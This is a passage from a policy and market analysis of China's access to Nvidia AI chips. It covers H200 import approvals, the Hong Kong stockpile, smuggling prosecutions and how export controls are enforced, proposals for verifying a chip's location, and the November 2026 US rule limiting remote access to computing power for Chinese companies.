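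| Stage | Number of Nvidia chips |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders for the H200, December 2025 | more than 2 million |
| American approvals to May 2026 | nearly 580,000 |
| Reported limit on Chinese approvals, July 2026 | fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| H200s that each of several large companies had received by then | about 10,000 |

A limit of 200,000 chips would still protect most of the market for domestic chipmakers. At $27,000 each, the chips would cost about 38 billion yuan, roughly a tenth of the forecast market for 2026. Nvidia's reported sales suggest that it delivered about 96,000 chips in the quarter to October, so companies may have used about half of the limit before Nvidia stopped shipping in November.

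### The chips in Hong Kong

In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs border, so companies can take delivery of chips there without bringing them into the mainland market, which Beijing wants to keep for domestic suppliers.

This seems to have been deliberate. In August, Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong. It noted that Hong Kong doesn't have enough power to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or cooling. For most of these chips, allowing companies to buy them but keep them in Hong Kong was therefore close to refusing the purchase.

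The origin of the stockpile is less clear. According to Quaggin, almost no H200s had reached the mainland or Hong Kong by mid-July, so nearly all of these chips must have arrived within four months. The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. If Nvidia moved its own stock to Hong Kong and still owned it, that would explain why the chips do not appear in its sales.

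The 600,000 figure is still doubtful because, together with the chips already delivered, it would be more than Washington had approved by May. Either BIS issued more licences after May or the two people overstated the total.

The stockpile matters to investors even if the true number is lower. Six hundred thousand H200s would provide about 60 per cent as much computing power as Chinese companies rented abroad in 2026, and about 13 per cent of the Institute for Progress's estimate of the national total.

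### AI developers against chipmakers

Jimmy Goodrich, of the research organisation RAND, told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that China wants both the best chips and domestic chips, and that the two goals conflict. Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek need Nvidia's chips to keep up with American developers. Huawei wants the government to keep Nvidia's chips out so that these companies buy from Huawei, and a chipmaker also needs to know that the orders will continue.

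Reserving inference for domestic chips gives Chinese chipmakers steady orders in a large and growing market and lets AI developers keep Nvidia chips for training. Training suffers most from slow links between chips, failures and immature software, while small groups of chips can handle inference. DeepSeek divided its work this way in 2025, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025).

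Reserving Nvidia chips for training and leaving inference to domestic chips suits the domestic chips less well than it appears to, because inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth and Chinese chipmakers are short of good memory. The division is also hard to enforce, since the same H200 can train a model one month and serve users the next. Officials can count chips at the border much more easily than they can check how each one is used, so the limit on numbers probably protects domestic makers better than the limit on use.

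Nvidia's workstation cards may undermine the division altogether. The big internet companies ordered their millions of RTX Pro 5500s mainly for inference, the work Beijing wants domestic chips to do. The card performs about as well as the cancelled RTX Pro 6000D, according to The Indian Express, but by early December there was no report that Beijing had issued a similar order against it.

### Self-reliance, bargaining or rationing

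Officials have not explained these changes, and analysts disagree about the purpose behind them.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted "semiconductor independence" and meant to support Huawei. Much of the record fits this view, including the ban in state-funded data centres and the plan for a national data-centre network with 80 per cent domestic chips. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) also reports that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion of incentives for its chip industry. Sacks's statement is weak evidence, however, because he relied on a news article he did not name. A fixed policy of refusal also does not explain why officials began approving purchases seven months later.

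Others see the refusals as a bargaining position. When the Cyberspace Administration stopped purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, Jensen Huang said that China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out" (Crouse, 2025, *Huang 'Disappointed' as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips*). The Taipei Times article suggested that Beijing might be "putting on a show" of not wanting American chips while it prepared domestic ones. Mukherjee argues in *How the US and China are pursuing policies* that each country can hurt the other because the United States dominates advanced chip design and China dominates critical mineral processing.

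The timing partly supports this view. Four months after Beijing turned down the H20, Washington offered the H200, which is about six times as powerful. But Beijing then refused the H200 for half a year, and it would probably have accepted sooner if it had been holding out for a better Nvidia chip. It may have wanted something else, such as newer chips or tariff relief, but no report describes such a demand.

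The third possibility is that Beijing rations Nvidia chips, letting in more when computing power is short and fewer when domestic makers can fill the gap. Analysts who spoke to Feng called the July approvals a "middle-ground solution" that would ease the shortage of computing power for training while domestic chipmakers improved. Similarly, Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that China wants to push Nvidia out eventually but needs its chips for now, so it has alternately blocked and allowed imports since mid-2025, according to EconoTimes.

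Smith also notes that when Washington restricted rented computing power in November 2026, Beijing called the rule economic coercion and threatened countermeasures. Beijing would have had little reason to object if it only wanted its companies to stop using Nvidia. Smith has a reason to stress how much China needs the remaining channels, because he wants Washington to close them, but the protest itself is public.

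Rationing best explains why Beijing refused Nvidia chips in 2025, when officials believed that domestic supply was sufficient, and approved purchases in 2026, when it clearly was not. Rationing is also compatible with self-reliance as a long-term aim. The two views differ over what Beijing will do while the shortage lasts.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

| Event | If the aim is self-reliance now | If Beijing is bargaining | If Beijing is rationing |
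|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies lose rented computing power | Limits stay in place | Limits ease only as part of a deal | Officials approve more H200s |
| Washington allows sales of Blackwell chips | Beijing refuses them | Beijing accepts them, or asks for more | Beijing admits a limited number for training |
| Chinese factories produce many more chips | Limits stay or tighten | Little effect | Officials approve fewer Nvidia chips |
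| RTX Pro 5500 cards arrive in large numbers | Officials order companies to cancel | Depends on the state of talks | Officials allow them until domestic supply catches up |

The first of these events has already begun. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The start-up Zhipu may have to postpone its GLM-5.5 model from November to early 2027 or later, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. If Beijing is rationing, it should release some of the chips in Hong Kong in the following months.

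Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 makes its sales a less reliable sign of Chinese policy. If Nvidia still owns the stockpile in Hong Kong, the chips could stay there even after Beijing approves their import. Reports of NDRC approvals would then be better evidence, although the approvals are harder to confirm.

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, could also help show whether Beijing is rationing H200 imports. DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If the training succeeds, there is less reason to import H200s for training, and a government that was rationing them should approve fewer. If officials kept approving as many, they would probably be responding to something other than the shortage, such as talks with Washington.

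Looser limits on Nvidia purchases are less of a risk to investors in domestic chipmakers than they seem, because officials would let in the most Nvidia chips when those chipmakers are already selling everything they can produce.

Officials could misjudge the supply of domestic chips again. In September 2025 they overestimated it and left AI developers short. If they now underestimate it and allow purchases of several hundred thousand H200s shortly before new Chinese factories open, those chips will for years meet demand that domestic makers had expected to supply.

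## Smuggling and how the controls are enforced

Smugglers operate without an American licence or Beijing's consent. In late November 2026, traders in Shenzhen were offering servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that Washington bars from China, for up to $3.4 million each, five to six times the American price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). Chinese buyers can therefore still get the best chips illegally, but at prices too high to put much pressure on domestic chipmakers.

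American enforcement has several stages, and most of them take effect after a chip has left the country.

| Stage | What it can do | When | A recent weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller checks its customer | Spot shell companies and unexplained money | Before shipment | A long-dormant company bought tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips |
| Seller's audit or BIS end-use check | Find that chips are missing | After delivery | Prosecutors say inspectors saw non-working replicas |
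| Entity List | Block later sales to a named company | After an investigation | BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it |
| Criminal prosecution | Trace the people, money and route | Often a year or more later | Most of the chips had already gone |

### What a seller has to know

An exporter breaks the law if it ships a controlled chip knowing that it will go on to China without a licence. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. That makes House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast's accusation of "willful blindness" against Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang legally relevant. Mast also said that Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

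Some buyers in the criminal cases should have worried any seller. Hao Global, a Texas company, had been inactive for about ten years when it began buying Nvidia chips in October 2024, operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It received more than $50 million from China. In a Florida case, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

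Larger schemes are harder to spot because the buyer looks like a real data-centre business. Nvidia also sells many of its chips through server makers and distributors. Huang told senators on 3 December that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any.

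Until BIS changed the rules in November 2026, exporters could ship these chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so officials had no application to examine before shipment.

### Inspections after delivery

In an end-use check, BIS officers visit a buyer to confirm that it has the goods and uses them as it promised. Manufacturers carry out similar audits. Inspectors can find missing chips only if they can tell a working server from a non-working copy.

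In the largest smuggling case so far, the compliance team of Super Micro, an American server maker, recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had gone to China. One auditor was away enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for, according to the indictment as Scannell describes it in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (2026).

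A Commerce Department officer encountered the same kind of deception during an inspection in December 2025. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that, according to the indictment, Ting-Wei Sun, a broker who worked with Super Micro, helped stage the replicas and made false statements to the officer. A refused inspection can be more informative than a completed one. Huang testified that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on Nvidia's no-sale list after some checks on Megaspeed's shipments were blocked.

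BIS also has little money for this work, and its budget is a fraction of the sums involved in the smuggling cases (Dennis 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). Congress gave the whole bureau about $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year, for both licensing and enforcement. The servers that prosecutors say went to China in the Super Micro case alone were worth more than two and a half times that amount.

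### Blacklisting Megaspeed

Officials normally refuse licences for sales to a company on the Entity List, and the listing is also a warning to other sellers. BIS treats a deal with a listed company as a red flag, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*.

Megaspeed's case shows how slow enforcement can be. American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS did not blacklist Megaspeed and six related companies until 23 November 2026, eleven days after Huang resigned over his affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Megaspeed says that it follows American export rules. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba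 called Apex's listing "erroneous" and denied diverting chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Chris McGuire, a former export control official at the National Security Council, argues that listing Megaspeed will achieve nothing. BIS did not attach a foreign direct product rule to the listing, so Megaspeed could still buy chips made abroad unless another American rule covers them, according to Head Topics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). His objection seems too strong for Nvidia's best chips, because the separate direct product rule for advanced computing already covers them worldwide, but it is more convincing for less powerful chips.

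BIS had listed no one for over a year, partly because the administration did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. It had held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

### The criminal cases

Prosecutors can obtain bank records, emails and testimony that a seller never sees. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the 1 October arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a server company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through third countries.

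One order in the indictment was for 27 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $7.6 million in total. A packing list showed that they were shipped to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024. Lui's alleged exports took place mostly in 2023 and 2024, about two years before the charges.

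The Super Micro indictment is larger. AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Southeast Asian company ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors allege at least $510 million worth went to China. Headlines often give $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. Super Micro faces no charges. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

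In Texas, Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global admitted smuggling, according to *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas. Their case covers $160 million in actual and attempted exports, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China. Agents intercepted some of the rest, including 32 chips in Atlanta.

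| Case | Charges | Value or quantity | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, 2024–2025 | Conspiracy to break export controls and defraud the US; smuggling | At least $510 million allegedly diverted | Sun pleaded guilty in autumn 2026, with sentencing due on 8 September 2027; co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027; a third man is at large |
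| Earthmade Computer, 2023–2024 | Conspiracy to break export controls and launder money; smuggling | More than $300 million alleged | Lui arrested, 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global, October 2024 to May 2025 | Smuggling; unlawful export | At least $160 million, including attempts | Hsu and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan | Separate alleged schemes linked to the Texas investigation | More than $30 million seized | Both arrested, late 2025 |
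| Janford Realtor, from 2023 | Smuggling, conspiracy, money laundering | Hundreds of chips alleged | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Taiwanese prosecution over B300 servers | 74 of 130 servers allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted, 24 August 2026 |

In *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, Maruccia treated the Janford arrests and Beijing's turn to domestic chips as effectively ending that smuggling operation. Other networks evidently carried on.

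Lui could face a maximum of 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*, but actual sentences can be much shorter. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips, as Clough reports in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). Convictions are not certain either, since a judge in one of the American cases has excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes.

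### How much gets through

The court cases account for only a small part of the estimated trade. The $510 million and $300 million alleged in the two largest cases and the $50 million that reached China in the Texas case total $860 million. That would buy roughly 24,500 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order, about $35,000 per chip including its share of the server. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the smuggled total to the end of 2025 is 290,000, nearly twelve times as large. The comparison is rough because some of the servers held newer chips that provide more computing power per dollar.

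Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress estimated chips or computing power. Press reports give values in dollars instead:

| Estimate | What it counts | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in the three months to July 2025 | Nvidia chips reaching restricted destinations | Press report; method not stated where cited |
| Wall Street Journal: about $12 billion, March 2024 to June 2025 | Shipments to China that Megaspeed allegedly handled | Press investigation |
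| Bloomberg: at least $4.6 billion, 2023 to November 2025 | Imports by Megaspeed and affiliates, whether or not diverted | Reported import values |

The two press estimates of smuggling are inconsistent. Semana's *Nvidia toma drástica decisión sobre sus chips* relays the $12 billion figure, which averages $750 million a month. Three months at that rate would total $2.25 billion, more than twice the $1 billion that *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) cites for all smuggling over three months. The smaller estimate may cover only chips that traders sold openly, or the larger one may be too high.

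Megaspeed could not have diverted $12 billion of chips if it and its affiliates imported only the $4.6 billion that Bloomberg reported. But Bloomberg's figure is a minimum, so the company may have imported much more, or it may have arranged shipments through others. If the $12 billion is right, it would have bought about 340,000 H100s at the Earthmade price, and the true total is well above the bottom of Epoch AI's range. However, Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department has not publicly charged the company.

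### Unofficial prices

Prices give a more frequent signal of how well the controls are enforced than indictments do, and they do not depend on catching anyone. If smugglers could easily bring in more servers, competition between them would push the Chinese price down towards the American price plus the cost of smuggling. Instead, the gap between the two prices has widened.

| Date | Eight-chip H200 server (yuan) | Eight-chip Blackwell server (yuan) |
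|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.1–2.2 million | about 4 million |
| Spring 2026 | 4.8–5 million | about 7 million |
| Mid-September 2026 | about 5.75 million | – |
| End of October 2026 | more than 6 million | more than 20 million |

Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Spot "Cleared by the Hour"* (2026) gives the H200 prices up to September, and CNA gives the October prices, which came from one person. The earlier Blackwell prices, for the B300, are from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), which put the American price at about $550,000 in April. Later in the year, traders told the Financial Times that the price of a B300 server had passed 8 million yuan, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

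Four people in the industry told Reuters that the price rise in spring followed the Super Micro arrests, which frightened suppliers. But Chinese demand for computing power was also growing quickly. Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu each reported that use of their models had grown as much as six or seven times between December and early spring. The price is therefore a good measure of scarcity, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from enforcement and how much from demand.

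The market is also thin. Shanghai Metals Market found that in September most sellers of H200 servers wanted to sell at least 32 at a time, while most buyers wanted fewer than ten. Many deals failed for that reason, so there may have been few sales at the quoted prices.

Tougher enforcement partly works against itself, because it raises the profit margin on smuggling and attracts people willing to take the risk. A smuggler who bought a Blackwell server at the American price in April could have sold it in October for about $2.5 million more. Buyers are paying five times the American price even though Nvidia does not support or repair diverted systems, which is why the company calls smuggling "a losing proposition".

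### What the premium means for domestic chips

The price ceiling formula gives the most a domestic chipmaker could charge a buyer whose only alternative is a smuggled H200. As in the earlier example, suppose the domestic chip does 60 per cent of the work and moving software costs 30,000 yuan per chip. The Nvidia price below is an eighth of the server price, which slightly overstates the chip's value because the server price includes other parts.

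| Where the buyer gets an H200 | Nvidia price per chip (yuan) | Domestic price ceiling (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sale at the reported $27,000 | about 190,000 | about 84,000 |
| Unofficial market, late 2025 | about 270,000 | about 130,000 |
| Unofficial market, late October 2026 | about 750,000 | about 420,000 |

In the earlier example, a company with limited factory capacity could break even only if buyers paid more than about 283,000 yuan for the Nvidia chip. The October price was far above that level, but a year earlier it was just below.

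Domestic prices seem to be much lower than the October ceiling. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 costs about $8 million, or roughly 147,000 yuan per chip, including the equipment that links the chips. On the same assumptions, the price of an H200 server would have to fall to about 2.4 million yuan before Huawei had to charge less. That leaves Huawei plenty of room, although a return to late-2025 prices would remove it.

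For investors valuing a chipmaker, 420,000 yuan is a poor guide to what it could charge. Large Chinese companies avoid owning smuggled hardware because they fear American sanctions, so for many of them the real alternative is to wait for legal chips or rent chips abroad. The premium could also disappear quickly if Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong.

### How a chip could show where it is

A seller's paperwork records where a chip was supposed to go. Export controls by themselves provide no way to check where it ended up, as Ansari points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Location verification would let the chip provide some of that evidence after the sale:

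1. A server in a known place, such as Singapore, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in 15 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is much less informative, because the chip may be in China or the network may be congested.

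By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software to verify a chip's location, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. The software estimated the location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, and it came first to Blackwell chips.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, so they can show American auditors where their chips are. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The software already covered more than 100,000 processors, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia also created the posts of chief compliance officer, chief security officer and vice-president for global intelligence and national security.

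TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say exactly how it would check location. Nvidia plans to keep inspecting sites in person but has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Two bills in Congress, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have support from both parties. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location verification on controlled chips that leave the United States and make exporters report suspected diversion to BIS. The AI Overwatch Act would mainly give Congress power to review sales.

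### Objections to location checks

An operator who moves a chip can try to hide the extra distance within the normal variation in the reply times used to check its location. In simulations by Rajaraman and colleagues, replies over an ordinary 5G connection varied by about 39 milliseconds, enough to hide a chip nearly 4,000 kilometres away. They propose building a dedicated 5G radio into the chip's package, which in simulation cut the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. No one has built this hardware, and the simulation covered one device on an otherwise idle network.

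Defenders of location checks can argue that BIS mostly needs to know which country a chip is in. This argument works well for Singapore, which is far from mainland China, but is weaker for Thailand, because Bangkok is only about 1,300 kilometres from the Chinese city of Kunming.

**Tampering.** Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's own servers, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the customer can disable or remove it. If a chip stops reporting, Nvidia would at least know where to send an inspector, if it follows up. The software can confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Rubin chips are genuine, but it can't do so for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the chips in most of the American cases.

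Ansari argues that the hardware only needs to reveal tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because no design can prevent it altogether. Ansari cites an estimate that stronger protections inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. These protections would not affect chips that smugglers have already moved.

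Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Software experts told Reuters that Nvidia could verify where its chips are without weakening its products. A check that only reports a chip's location is much less dangerous than one that can turn the chip off. Nvidia's objection applies more directly to the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, which stops the chip from computing when its proof of location expires, so an attacker who blocked the signal could shut down an honest customer's data centre.

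American proposals for location tracking have already led Beijing to question Nvidia about the H20. A legal requirement for tracking would give Chinese officials a stronger reason to refuse licensed chips. Supporters can reply that the checks are aimed mainly at data centres in Southeast Asia, whose operators do not need Beijing's trust. The requirement would help Chinese chipmakers by reducing the number of smuggled chips that reach their customers and by giving Beijing another argument against buying legal ones.

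## Renting Nvidia computing power outside China

A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia uses them remotely, without taking delivery. Its engineers in China send code and data over the network and get back a trained model or the output of a finished one. Until November 2026, such rentals were Chinese companies' largest legal source of Nvidia computing power, at about one million H100-equivalents. BIS now requires a licence for all but small rentals. If BIS can enforce the rule, it will close off this source.

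### Why renting was lawful

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that move to another country or another holder. A customer who rents time on a chip receives none of these. BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that computing capacity falls outside its regulations, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's reason, which is that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

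BIS kept this position when it restricted AI chips in 2022. In October 2023 it wrote that it was concerned about Chinese companies renting what amounted to a supercomputer and was still considering how to respond, as Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) recounts. That month it also began to require a licence for chips sent to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not explain whether a chip that a Malaysian company owns and rents to ByteDance is "for" ByteDance. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that renting therefore appeared lawful, at least as BIS enforced the rules.

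The Biden administration tried to close the gap in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. One part limited how many chips most countries could import. Eighteen allies could buy freely, while a country outside that group, such as Malaysia, got a default allocation of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. Chinese companies rented enough chips in 2026 to use up the allocations of twenty such countries.

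Another part covered the weights, or learned parameters, of the most advanced closed AI models. It would have indirectly restricted certain cloud services for Chinese customers, because BIS would have presumed that those services led to an unlicensed export of the weights.

On 14 May 2025, a day before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The American AI industry had opposed it, and it left several friendly countries, including Israel and Iceland, out of the group that could buy chips freely. BIS took eighteen months to publish a replacement.

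### The rental business

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of advanced American AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Operators there bought servers, often with bank loans, and rented them to Chinese companies that could not import the same chips.

Moonshot AI's contract in Indonesia shows how much these customers wanted the capacity. The company agreed to pay $150 million for access to a cluster of B300s that a Southeast Asian neocloud planned to open as early as 2027. It would pay about half in advance, compared with the usual advance of around 15 per cent, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

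Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November, was one of the larger importers. Its reported imports were worth at least $4.6 billion, enough to buy about 130,000 H100s at the price in the Earthmade order. If Megaspeed had rented all of them to Chinese companies, it would have supplied about an eighth of the computing power that Chinese companies used abroad in 2026.

Megaspeed also shows why it is hard to tell renting from smuggling, since both begin with the same purchase from the same supplier. An operator could lawfully rent a server in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, but it broke the law if it shipped the same server to Shenzhen.

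Chinese companies were also looking for computing power further away. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe less than two weeks before BIS announced the new rule.

### What section 744.24 requires

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale reads that unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to act.

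The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A company needs a licence to export or transfer a controlled AI chip or server if it knows that the item will go to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to Chinese companies. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, and it also covers customers from Macau and the other 21 countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

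An H200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them without a licence under the 12,000,000 TPP limit. The National Law Review's article gives the equivalent numbers for newer chips.

| Hardware | TPP of each | Most that stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 |
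| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 3 racks |

This is a small amount for an AI developer. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 have a combined TPP 2.7 times the limit, so the same training run would take about 2.7 times as long with the permitted computing power. The limit is less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that a customer could receive each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, although that rule counted shipments rather than access.

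An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between two buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if only a network connects them. As with chip sales, a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says the rule also covers an intermediary that uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company or to supply a model to one.

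The rule can apply to a chip long after its delivery. If a data centre in Thailand that has served only Thai customers takes on a Chinese one above the limit, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, which needs a licence even if the servers stay in place. Whoever owns or operates the chips is responsible, even if they had no part in importing them. American cloud companies get no exemption for their foreign sites.

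BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. This matters to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system. The data centre must provide the computing power only for that purpose, so ByteDance could not train a chatbot on the same chips at other times. The exporter must also report the arrangement.

### Checks on customers and existing contracts

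BIS now expects a company selling chips or servers to a data centre to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A seller that needs no licence must still warn the recipient that serving Chinese companies above the limit later would require one.

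Data centres that already provided more than the limit before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. It warns that data centres that continue to exceed the limit without a licence will face future export restrictions.

The terms of this transition are unclear. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is uncertain which existing arrangements qualify. The wording covers data centres that already provide the computing power, so a customer with a signed contract for a site still under construction, as Moonshot's Indonesian cluster was, probably gets no extra time.

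BIS also claims that some of these rentals were never lawful. On its current reading of the October 2023 rule, a chip is "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 per cent of its computing power. A rental below the new limit can still meet this test. For example, a Chinese company that rents 600 of the 1,000 H200s at a site uses only 9.5 million TPP, but that is 60 per cent of the site's computing power.

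BIS says that companies in breach of the older requirement should voluntarily disclose the breach. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements significant but contestable. These claims also give operators a reason not to apply for the new licence, because an application would reveal customers whose arrangements BIS may consider to have been illegal since 2023.

### The five-country requirement

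Sellers now also need a licence for controlled chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even when no Chinese customer is involved. Officials will consider how effective each country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Companies with an American parent do not need this licence, but their suppliers must report the buyer, destination, product and quantity to BIS every month. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence, but it would still need one to provide a Chinese customer with more than 12,000,000 TPP.

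The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced, including its per-country limits and its control on model weights. The replacement is narrower because it lets most countries buy as many chips as they want for customers who are not from China or another embargoed country. But it restricts Chinese customers more directly than the old rule would have.

### Whether the 2018 law covers a service

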